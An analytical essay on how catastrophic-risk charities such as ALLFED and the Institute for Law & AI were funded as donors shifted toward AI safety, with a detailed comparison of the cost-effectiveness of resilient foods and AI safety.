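The Millennium Project now has very little income. Cause IQ's *Millennium Project Corporation* lists its total income for 2019 as $24,880, nearly all of it earned from its own services rather than donated. For 2021 to 2023, the project filed only a short notice that the IRS accepts from charities taking in less than $50,000. Its coordinating office listed six people in 2024, including Jerome Glenn. An income that small could hardly pay one of them full time, so the project presumably runs mostly on unpaid work. The filings cover only the corporation in Washington, though, and some of the national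 nodes may raise their own money.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which has at most ten employees, now relies on donations. Neither the Observatory nor the Swedish foundation files with the IRS, so there are no yearly figures to compare with those of the other three.

ALLFED and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) are both American charities large enough that they must file full accounts. They started 2022 in similar positions, with some of the same donors.

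### How ALLFED lost its main donor

Most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer on Glenn's AGI panel. In 2021 Tallinn gave ALLFED $1,154,000 through the fund (ALLFED 2022). ALLFED also had a grant from FTX's Future Fund. It expanded in 2022, hiring six research associates and four operations staff.

FTX collapsed that November. ALLFED told supporters that its finances had unexpectedly worsened, and that Tallinn's gift was a major reason it could "weather this storm". It recovered quickly, taking in $2.53 million in 2023 and spending $0.86 million, according to *Allfed Institute*, ProPublica's collection of the charity's tax filings. But it was still vulnerable, because most of its money now depended on one fund's opinion of it.

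The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a panel of "recommenders", who each estimate how much good an applicant would do with its first few thousand dollars, the next few thousand, and so on. Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender. Software then works out a set of grants, which he can adjust. An applicant can therefore get little money even if nobody has a low opinion of it, because the recommenders think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

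In 2024 ALLFED received $113,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about a tenth of the 2021 figure. Six of the twelve recommenders sat in the main group, and they gave ALLFED nothing, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). More than half of the money came from a smaller group set up to consider freedom and the concentration of power, and the rest came from a calculation that averaged all the recommenders' views.

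ALLFED learned at the end of that year that it would get far less than it had expected. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, attributed this to the fund's shift toward AI safety. He asked for $800,000 during 2025. He wrote that without new money, ALLFED would have to halve its budget and significantly cut its team in June.

The emergency looks a little less sudden in ALLFED's accounts than it did in the appeal. ALLFED's income fell to $495,036 in 2024, but it ended the year with net assets of $1.76 million, enough for about 20 months at that year's rate of spending. Donors may have given some of this money for particular projects. A charity that expects little new income also has to make cuts well before its money runs out, or it can't pay anyone to finish the work. Still, Denkenberger did not mention the reserve in the appeal, and donors would probably have wanted to know about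 it.

One reader of the appeal gave $100, another 1,000 New Zealand dollars, and a third about $6,000. It would take more than 170 gifts of $6,000 to make up the difference between what Tallinn's fund gave in 2021 and in 2024.

The donor who gave $6,000 asked why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wasn't paying for this work. ALLFED replied that it had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Several of the funder's teams had discussed the appeal and concluded that ALLFED was not a fit, but had not given it a direct reason. So when Tallinn's fund changed its priorities, the largest funder in the field did not take its place.

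By November 2025, ALLFED had halved its programs and its team and put several food projects on hold. It was looking for around $400,000, on top of what it expected from major funders, to keep its core staff and most important projects going for a year. A group of donors offered to match gifts, but only up to $20,000.

ALLFED also published a price list. A year of research on a nuclear war that destroyed industry as well as harvests would cost $80,000, as would a year of planning to keep vital services running in a pandemic. About $30,000 would let students continue converting cars to generate electricity. Food plans for Australia or Southeast Asia would each cost at least $90,000, and field trials of crops under nuclear winter conditions up to $600,000. ALLFED said it would accept money for any one of these projects that excited a donor. This is sensible fundraising, but it now gives donors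 more influence over what ALLFED studies than they had when it could rely on general support.

ALLFED therefore began 2026 at half its earlier size and still short of money. The latest grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not helped much. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, less than the $40,000 the fund had already advanced it. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and opened separate competitions for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, partly to reach groups it had not supported before. None of these competitions is about surviving catastrophes in general, but the climate one invited work on agricultural innovation, which might include ALLFED's research on crops.

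### Where the money went

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its support for ALLFED even though it was not running out of money. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund distributed about $19.4 million over two rounds in 2021 and $19.9 million in its main round of 2024. The 2025 round came to nearly $35 million. ALLFED's share fell from about 6% in 2021 to 0.6% in 2024 and less than 0.1% in 2025.

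*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) estimates how much of the funding went to each cause. The writer is apparently Juan García Martínez, a researcher at ALLFED, so he had a stake in the answer. He looked at the websites of 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two causes, based on its work in the previous two years. For each cause, he calculated a minimum by counting only funding to organizations that clearly worked mainly on it, and a maximum by counting all funding to any organization that worked on it at all. His best guess was the average of the two.

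By this method, AI received $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86%. Biosecurity received $2.6 million. Other global catastrophic risks received about $161,000, or about 0.5%, with a range of $30,000 to $292,000. The low end equals ALLFED's grant, so ALLFED seems to have been the only recipient he was sure worked mainly on those risks. The classification is rough, but AI's share stays above 80% even at his minimum estimate.

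The fund supported more of this work in 2024, when it recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, which promotes policies on global catastrophic risk, and $53,000 for Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Neither is on the 2025 list. They may not have applied, or they may have found money elsewhere.

Other large donors moved in the same direction. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The $111 million increase is more than 100 times what ALLFED spent in 2024. ALLFED counted only two funders in its circle that still seemed active on nuclear risk, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. It added that some other donors were busy filling the gap in global health left by USAID, the American aid agency.

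### LawAI's income after it turned to AI

Like ALLFED, LawAI lost FTX's Future Fund as a donor in 2022, and it had relied on the fund more heavily than ALLFED had. According to the EA Forum, LawAI had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund by July of that year and just over $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If all the FTX money arrived in 2022, it made up about four fifths of LawAI's income that year.

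The tax filings in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which is still LawAI's legal name, show what followed. Here they are beside ALLFED's, in millions of dollars:

| Year | ALLFED income | ALLFED spending | LawAI income | LawAI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| 2023 | 2.53 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| 2024 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 7.85 | 2.06 |

(ALLFED became an independent charity only in 2022 and had operated under another organization until then, which is probably why its first return shows no spending.)

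LawAI's income fell by a third in 2023, while it was shifting its focus to AI, and it ended the year with enough money for about ten weeks. In 2024 its income was eight times as large, and it ended the year with $6 million in reserves, enough to cover nearly three years of spending.

Income exaggerates LawAI's growth, because a charity may record a large gift in one year and spend it over several. Spending, which rose by 84%, is a better guide to how much more work LawAI could do. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* lists 28 employees for LawAI in 2026. That count may not be exact, since the wiki's figure for LawAI's 2022 income is more than $350,000 too low, but LawAI is clearly much bigger than it was in 2022.

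It is hard to tell who paid for this. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* traces $4.97 million of the 2024 income to the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages accounts for donors who decide where the money should go, so its name on a tax form doesn't reveal whose money it was, or whether it came from one donor or several. Good Ventures, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $75,000 for a summer fellowship. LawAI is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 or 2025 lists, so Tallinn's fund does not seem to have paid for the increase.

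Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thought LawAI could use more funding. It wrote that LawAI planned to hire more staff for research, policy advice and training.

### How much attention does each group give to AI?

No single measure works for all of these organizations, because one publishes a big report every two years, another runs crop trials and another mostly writes for newspapers. The table uses the measure that best represents each group's work.

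| Organization | Measure | Attention to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Risks in its main report | 1 of 12 in 2015; 1 of 5 in 2025, on military uses only |
| ALLFED | Main studies it highlighted in November 2025 | 0 of 7 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Barten's titled forum posts, March 2023 to January 2026 | 17 of 17 |
| Millennium Project | Its 15 Global Challenges | Part of 1 of 15 |
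| Institute for Law & AI | Areas of research | 1 of 4 in 2020; all of them now |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) | Publications in its 2024 review | 5 of 11 |

The Millennium Project's figure is the most misleading, because AI is a small part of its list of challenges but AGI has been the subject of its most visible campaign since 2024. ALLFED's figure is zero, although it presents AI as one more cause of the disasters it plans for. Its studies cover subjects such as seaweed, trade, nutrition and city water supplies, and would be much the same if AI did not exist.

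### Did money choose the risks?

If funding determined what these groups work on, we would expect those that depend on donors to have shifted toward AI after the donors did.

LawAI partly fits this pattern. It needed donors, had just lost its biggest one, and chose AI, which donors were about to favor. But it announced the change in May 2023, and the large gifts came in 2024. LawAI said its researchers had come to expect transformative AI much sooner. It may also have guessed where the money was going. A group with so little in reserve has good reason to think about what donors want, and its leaders could have done so while sincerely believing that AI mattered most.

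The donors were also changing their minds, based on much the same evidence. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that he had at first doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He half expected progress to slow each year, but it didn't, and people who predicted that AGI would come soon had been much more accurate than he had. If ChatGPT and its successors persuaded both the lawyers and their funders, the two groups would have shifted toward AI risk together even if neither had influenced the other.

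The founders' own interests explain the choice of risks at the Millennium Project and the Existential Risk Observatory better than money does. Glenn was writing about AI decades before anyone was paying for work on AGI. When Tallinn's fund gave the Millennium Project $15,950 in 2025, equal to nearly two thirds of the project's 2019 income, the AGI study had already been under way for at least two years. Tallinn knew of the study from serving on Glenn's panel. The Observatory narrowed its work to AI even though the fund's 2024 and 2025 lists show no grants to it.

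The Global Challenges Foundation doesn't need donors and has not followed the trend, which fits the idea that an endowment protects an organization from fashion. But its funding and fixed mission were the same in 2015, when it published a long discussion of the loss of control over AI, so neither can explain why it later stopped covering the subject. Szombatfalvy wrote the preface to that report, so he evidently had no objection. The foundation more likely stopped because it prefers risks that diplomats already discuss.

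ALLFED is the clearest case of an organization keeping its mission after losing funding. It continued studying food with half the staff rather than starting an AI safety program, and it argued more often that AI made its work necessary. That argument was not entirely new, since Denkenberger and his colleagues had compared the value of funding resilient foods and AI safety in a paper published by 2022. ALLFED's persistence does not show whether donors were right to prefer AI safety, which Denkenberger himself has always said should get more money in total.

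ORCG comes closest to showing that funding changes which risks an organization works on. It wanted to keep covering pandemics and food but found large grants only for AI, so its work could shift toward AI without anyone there changing their mind about which risks mattered.

Donors can also change which risks a whole field focuses on without influencing any group's choices. In 2023, LawAI accounted for 56% of the combined spending of LawAI and ALLFED. If LawAI spent at its 2024 level and ALLFED spent half of its 2024 level, LawAI's share would be 80%, even though both groups had kept to the subjects they chose in 2023 or earlier.

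## Is money for resilience as well spent as money for AI safety?

ALLFED's researchers calculate that the next dollar spent on preparing to feed people after a catastrophe does far more good than the next dollar spent on AI safety. Outside reviewers mostly think the preparation is worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin. The calculation also uses estimates of AI risk from 2022 or earlier, and newer estimates would change the answer for much of the money.

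### How ALLFED's model works

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared resilient foods with research on making AGI (AI that can do all human tasks at least as well as people) safe. They estimated the marginal cost-effectiveness of each, meaning how much good the next dollar would do for humanity's long-run future. Nobody can put a price on that future, so they expressed losses as percentages of its value.

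For resilient foods, the benefit per dollar is roughly:

chance of catastrophe per year × share of the future's value lost × share of that loss averted × years the preparation stays useful ÷ cost

David Denkenberger chose one set of inputs, partly from a survey of researchers, and his co-author Anders Sandberg chose another. These are their averages for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

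| Input | Denkenberger's version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future's value lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparing | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying Sandberg's averages gives:

0.005 × 0.07 × 0.20 × 75 ≈ 0.005

For $40 million, humanity would gain about 0.5% of the value of its future. This is equivalent to removing about 50 basis points (0.5 percentage points) of existential risk at about $800,000 per basis point.

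The full model also includes disasters that destroy about 10% of the world's food production, such as extreme weather on several continents at once. It makes a small deduction for moral hazard, the possibility that leaders who expect their people to survive will worry less about nuclear war. Each input is a range instead of a single value, and a computer picks random values from the ranges 32,000 times.

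Denkenberger and colleagues made two estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, which average about 5.5%. They assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety when dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Another researcher would cost $6 million over a career and, by drawing in others, would add 2.3 researchers in total.

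The results favor resilient foods in both versions:

| Money for resilient foods | Denkenberger: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence | Sandberg: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Hundred-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The advantage shrinks because the model has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. When Denkenberger and colleagues wrote, people had spent less than $1 million on this work. ALLFED spent nearly $2 million more in 2023 and 2024, so under the model the next dollar now does at most about a third as much good as it did then.

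"Confidence" here is the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods came out ahead. A figure of 98% doesn't mean the conclusion has a 98% chance of being right, because every simulation could share the same mistake. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this, and think there is more uncertainty outside their model than inside it.

### Which inputs drive the answer

Denkenberger's version depends most on how much a 10% loss of food production would damage the long-run future. The surveyed researchers' average answer was 13%, while Sandberg's average was 0.03%, more than 400 times lower. The survey question gave as an example the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, from which humanity recovered. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that a similar shock today might lead to nuclear war, but it is hard to believe that it would destroy 13% of the long-run future's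 value.

Only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey answered it. Two of the eight were co-authors of the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED. The paper acknowledges these biases and says they probably favor resilient foods.

In Sandberg's version, the chance of nuclear war matters most. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at once in Denkenberger's version, and five in Sandberg's, to make AI safety the better use of the next dollar, so they called the result robust. However, they only changed inputs on the food side. They did not test what would happen if AI were more dangerous, or safety research more effective, than they had assumed.

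### What outside reviewers thought of the comparison

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put his own numbers into an earlier version of the model. His inputs lowered the confidence that the next dollar would be better spent on resilient foods than on AI safety from ALLFED's 95% to about 50%. For $100 million, the figure fell from about 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was probably too low. He considered the case for having some organization in this area "relatively solid". He was less sure about ALLFED itself, because some of his colleagues doubted the quality of its work and it had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. ALLFED notes that his review is now several years old.

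The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, asked three specialists to evaluate the 2022 paper. Reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, names them as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgment, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Bates gave the paper 40 out of 100 overall, Hanea 80 and Janzwood 65, according to the compiled reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*.

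Bates thought the subject extremely important but considered it premature to move money from AI safety because of this paper alone. Bates objected that the paper compares resilient foods only with AI safety, not with doing nothing, so a mediocre food program would look excellent if the AI safety estimate were too low. Bates also found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could remove around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their cost estimate was probably low and that they had since raised it.

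Bates also questioned the logarithmic returns. If a food is useless until it is fully developed, spending achieves nothing until the last dollar. The authors answered that early research is cheap and raises the chance that later work will succeed. That is plausible for choosing which foods to develop, but less so for building a pilot factory, which makes no food until it is finished.

They added that they had wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. In their summary on ALLFED's website, Denkenberger and colleagues write that resilient foods "should be a top priority", which doesn't rule out AI safety as another.

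### A range that spans a factor of 1,200

Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities estimated the cost of reducing existential risk by testing how fast people could scale up resilient foods. Her central estimate, which ALLFED cites as independent support, was about $260 million per basis point. The 2022 paper's estimate, as stated in an earlier reply to Bates, was 500 basis points per billion dollars, or $2 million per basis point. Buhl's estimate is 130 times as high.

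Most of this gap comes from different views of what nuclear war would do. Buhl thought a full-scale war had a 0.12% to 2% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, while Denkenberger's version used a range of 1% to 90% for the share of the future lost.

Buhl spent 20 hours or less on the estimate and had no background in natural science. The 70% interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per basis point:

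$2.7 billion ÷ $2.2 million ≈ 1,200

At the central estimate, a $1 million gift lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by about 1 in 2.6 million. The interval runs from 1 in 22,000 at the cheap end to 1 in 27 million at the expensive end. Rethink Priorities' bar for a good project was $500 million per basis point, so the cheap end is more than 200 times better than the bar and the expensive end is more than five times worse. The interval covers only 70% of the probability, and the true cost could lie outside it.

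ALLFED quotes Buhl's remark that the project would meet the $500 million bar if the estimate were accurate, but ends the quotation just before Buhl adds that it would miss a stricter bar of $100 million. Buhl also thought the project was about a tenth as cost-effective as developing affordable, highly protective equipment for pandemics, and suspected that both bars were out of date because the available funding had changed.

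### Saving people who are alive today

Someone may doubt all these figures about the distant future and still want to prevent a famine. The usual standard for saving lives cheaply is GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for promising causes for donors. Its *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* estimates that persuading governments to prepare is around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell recommendation. A campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths on average, or one for every $170. If illness and economic damage are also counted, each $100,000 would save 24,000 years of healthy life.

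CEARCH estimated a 1 in 400 chance each year of a sudden cooling of at least 1°C over land, mostly from volcanoes. The policy specialists it asked gave a campaign of two people working for five years, on average, a 25% chance of a significant breakthrough in one country. CEARCH assumed that such a breakthrough would reduce the world's expected harm from cooling disasters by about a third of 1%. In Argentina, a promising start did not get the subject into the national plan, which is a reason for caution about the 25%, although it is only one case.

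CEARCH preferred advocacy to more research on new foods. In its model, much of the expected harm comes from cooling of 1 to 4°C, and in that range trade, less waste and diverting animal feed to people could prevent most of the famine. New foods would matter more in the worst winters, but countries would also find it hardest to build factories then.

ALLFED objected that CEARCH had underestimated both the chance of nuclear war and the number of weapons countries would use. It also argued that good advocacy needs research first. CEARCH's author agreed about the research and tested the effect of larger wars. Counting only wars with more than 1,000 detonations raised the cooling in a fairly severe case (worse than three quarters of the simulations) from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. Assuming more soot raised it to 3°C. The value of the work therefore depends more on the assumption about soot than on the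 size of the war.

Vasco Grilo, who reviewed CEARCH's report, thought the true cost-effectiveness was closer to 4 times GiveWell's than 30 times. The estimate had fallen to about a tenth of its first value during his review, and he expected it to fall further. He also noted that specialists tend to overrate work in their own field.

CEARCH's earlier *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a pilot project for one resilient food would be, on average, 14 times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity, but with a 53% chance of being less cost-effective than one. The average is high because the pilot has a small chance of an enormous benefit.

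The 14 also depended on how CEARCH combined different opinions about nuclear winter. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the simple average is about 5%, which nearly ignores the second expert. The geometric mean of the odds gives both more equal weight:

√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/95, or a probability of about 1%

A reader of the CEARCH study used this method on its three estimates, and the result fell from 14 times GiveWell to about 2.5.

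Grilo had separately estimated the famine deaths to expect from nuclear war. He gave equal weight to the scientists who predict severe nuclear winters and to the Los Alamos researchers who don't. His estimate would have been about 8 times as high if he had trusted only the first group, and about an eighth as high if he had trusted only the second. Using ALLFED's older cost figures, he got $29 per life saved, but he suspected those figures were very optimistic. ALLFED quotes him as guessing that the work's cost-effectiveness is in the same order of magnitude as that of GiveWell's top charities. Grilo was working for ALLFED as a contractor at the time, so he had no obvious reason to play down the value of its work.

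### What a donor can conclude

A donor who mainly wants to save people alive today can reasonably support food resilience. CEARCH and Grilo both thought it could compete with the best global health charities, even after Grilo's large reductions. But a donor to a malaria charity can be fairly sure of saving lives, while a donor to ALLFED will probably never learn whether the money helped, and will have saved nobody from famine if no catastrophe comes.

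The estimate of 30 times the value of GiveWell's charities applies to advocacy, which is only part of what ALLFED does, so the donor can't assume it holds for all of ALLFED's projects. A grant restricted to advocacy may not increase advocacy by much if ALLFED then spends its unrestricted money on something else. On the other hand, another large donor is unlikely to fund this work anyway. CEARCH evaluated proposals from ALLFED and similar groups and recommended grants to donors it works with, but none of those donors showed concrete interest.

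These comparisons with GiveWell also don't establish whether money is better spent on resilience than on AI safety. The most direct outside estimate is Sempere's 50%, which is five years old.

### The case for putting AI first

People who work on AI risk now give much higher estimates than the 5.5% in ALLFED's model. In February 2026, the organizers of a private summit on existential risk published answers from 59 attendees. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean 34%. The median respondent expected a 50% chance by 2033 of AGI, meaning AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

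The organizers had invited leaders in existential risk and AI safety, who are unlikely to have chosen that work if they thought the danger was small. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. Forecasters from a wider range of backgrounds disagree far more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

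The summit's figures would make a large difference to the results of ALLFED's model. If AI accounted for the whole 25%, AI safety would be about 4.5 times as valuable as the model assumes. Early AGI would also reduce the value of resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that the foods would stop being useful once AGI arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide better technology. In Sandberg's version, preparation is useful for 75 years on average, but this would fall to about seven years if AGI came in 2033.

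Together, these changes cut the advantage of resilient foods by a factor of about 50 in Sandberg's version and about 13 in Denkenberger's:

| Money for resilient foods | Denkenberger: original | Denkenberger: adjusted | Sandberg: original | Sandberg: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hundred-millionth dollar | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |

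This rough calculation leaves the other inputs unchanged. If doubling the work on AI safety would avert 30% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, every adjusted figure would fall by another factor of ten. Even without that change, AI safety would be the better use of the hundred-millionth dollar in both versions. The first few million dollars for resilient foods compare much better with AI safety.

Extinction also differs from even a terrible famine because nobody is left to recover. Survivors of a nuclear winter would have a long time to rebuild, since the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* makes this contrast, arguing that if AI caused extinction, humanity would probably lose control over the future for good. A donor who cares mostly about future generations therefore has reason to accept a much higher cost per life for work that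 prevents extinction.

### The case for resilience

AI safety now has far more money than food resilience. Suppose donors have spent $1 billion on one problem and $4 million on another, and both are equally easy to work on. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does as much good on either problem only if the first is 250 times as important. This is a reason to give something to a neglected field even if AI is much more dangerous. Its strength depends on the same assumption about returns that Bates criticized.

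Attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talented people more than money. When asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked below advocacy and policy. More money can still train people or pay them to change careers, but this takes time, and a second donor achieves little by funding an organization that can't find anyone to hire.

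Denkenberger and colleagues also argue that donors should spread money across prevention, response and resilience, because a catastrophe happens only if all three fail. Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time, response then fails 50% of the time, and resilience then fails 90% of the time, for an overall risk of 4.5%. Lowering the failure rate of resilience from 90% to 81% cuts that risk by a tenth, as does lowering that of prevention from 10% to 9%. If nobody has worked on resilience, improving it may be much cheaper.

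ALLFED applies this reasoning to the pandemics, cyberattacks and wars that AI might help cause. If AI makes these disasters more likely well before 2033, the adjusted figures would understate the value of the preparation.

### Would resilience help with the worst AI disasters?

The argument about layers works only if each layer can stop the disaster. Resilience can't stop an AI that kills everyone. Nor would it help against an AI that left people alive but permanently powerless, since those people might still be well fed.

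Resilience also does little against people who use AI to seize power. At the summit, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that danger, a clearer preference than for any other risk. A dictator with an army of obedient machines could stay in power even if the harvest failed. But hunger may make dictatorship more likely after a war, so food could help a little.

The AI-caused disasters that ALLFED plans for could kill billions of people, so they matter a great deal to anyone who cares about people alive today. They would add much less to the risk of extinction if Buhl is right that even a full-scale nuclear war would rarely lead to an existential catastrophe.

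Suppose that 90% of the existential risk from AI comes from takeover by machines or people, and 10% from disasters that people could survive at first. A perfect resilience program would then remove 10% of the risk, and a realistic one perhaps 1% or 2%. That might still be good value for $100 million. Resilience also has an indirect benefit that is hard to measure. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that survivors of a catastrophe might build AGI with worse values, so avoiding mass starvation could make later AI safer.

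ALLFED's reply therefore shows that its work remains useful in a world with dangerous AI, but it doesn't answer people who expect an AI takeover. ALLFED's researchers don't claim that resilience should replace AI safety. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues call AI safety more important overall.

The amounts in dispute are small. The $400,000 that ALLFED sought in late 2025 is about 0.25% of what Coefficient Giving alone spent on technical AI safety that year. A donor worried mainly about extinction should probably give most of their money to AI safety, but giving nothing to resilience makes sense only if they are quite confident that AI will either kill everyone or cause no great disaster.
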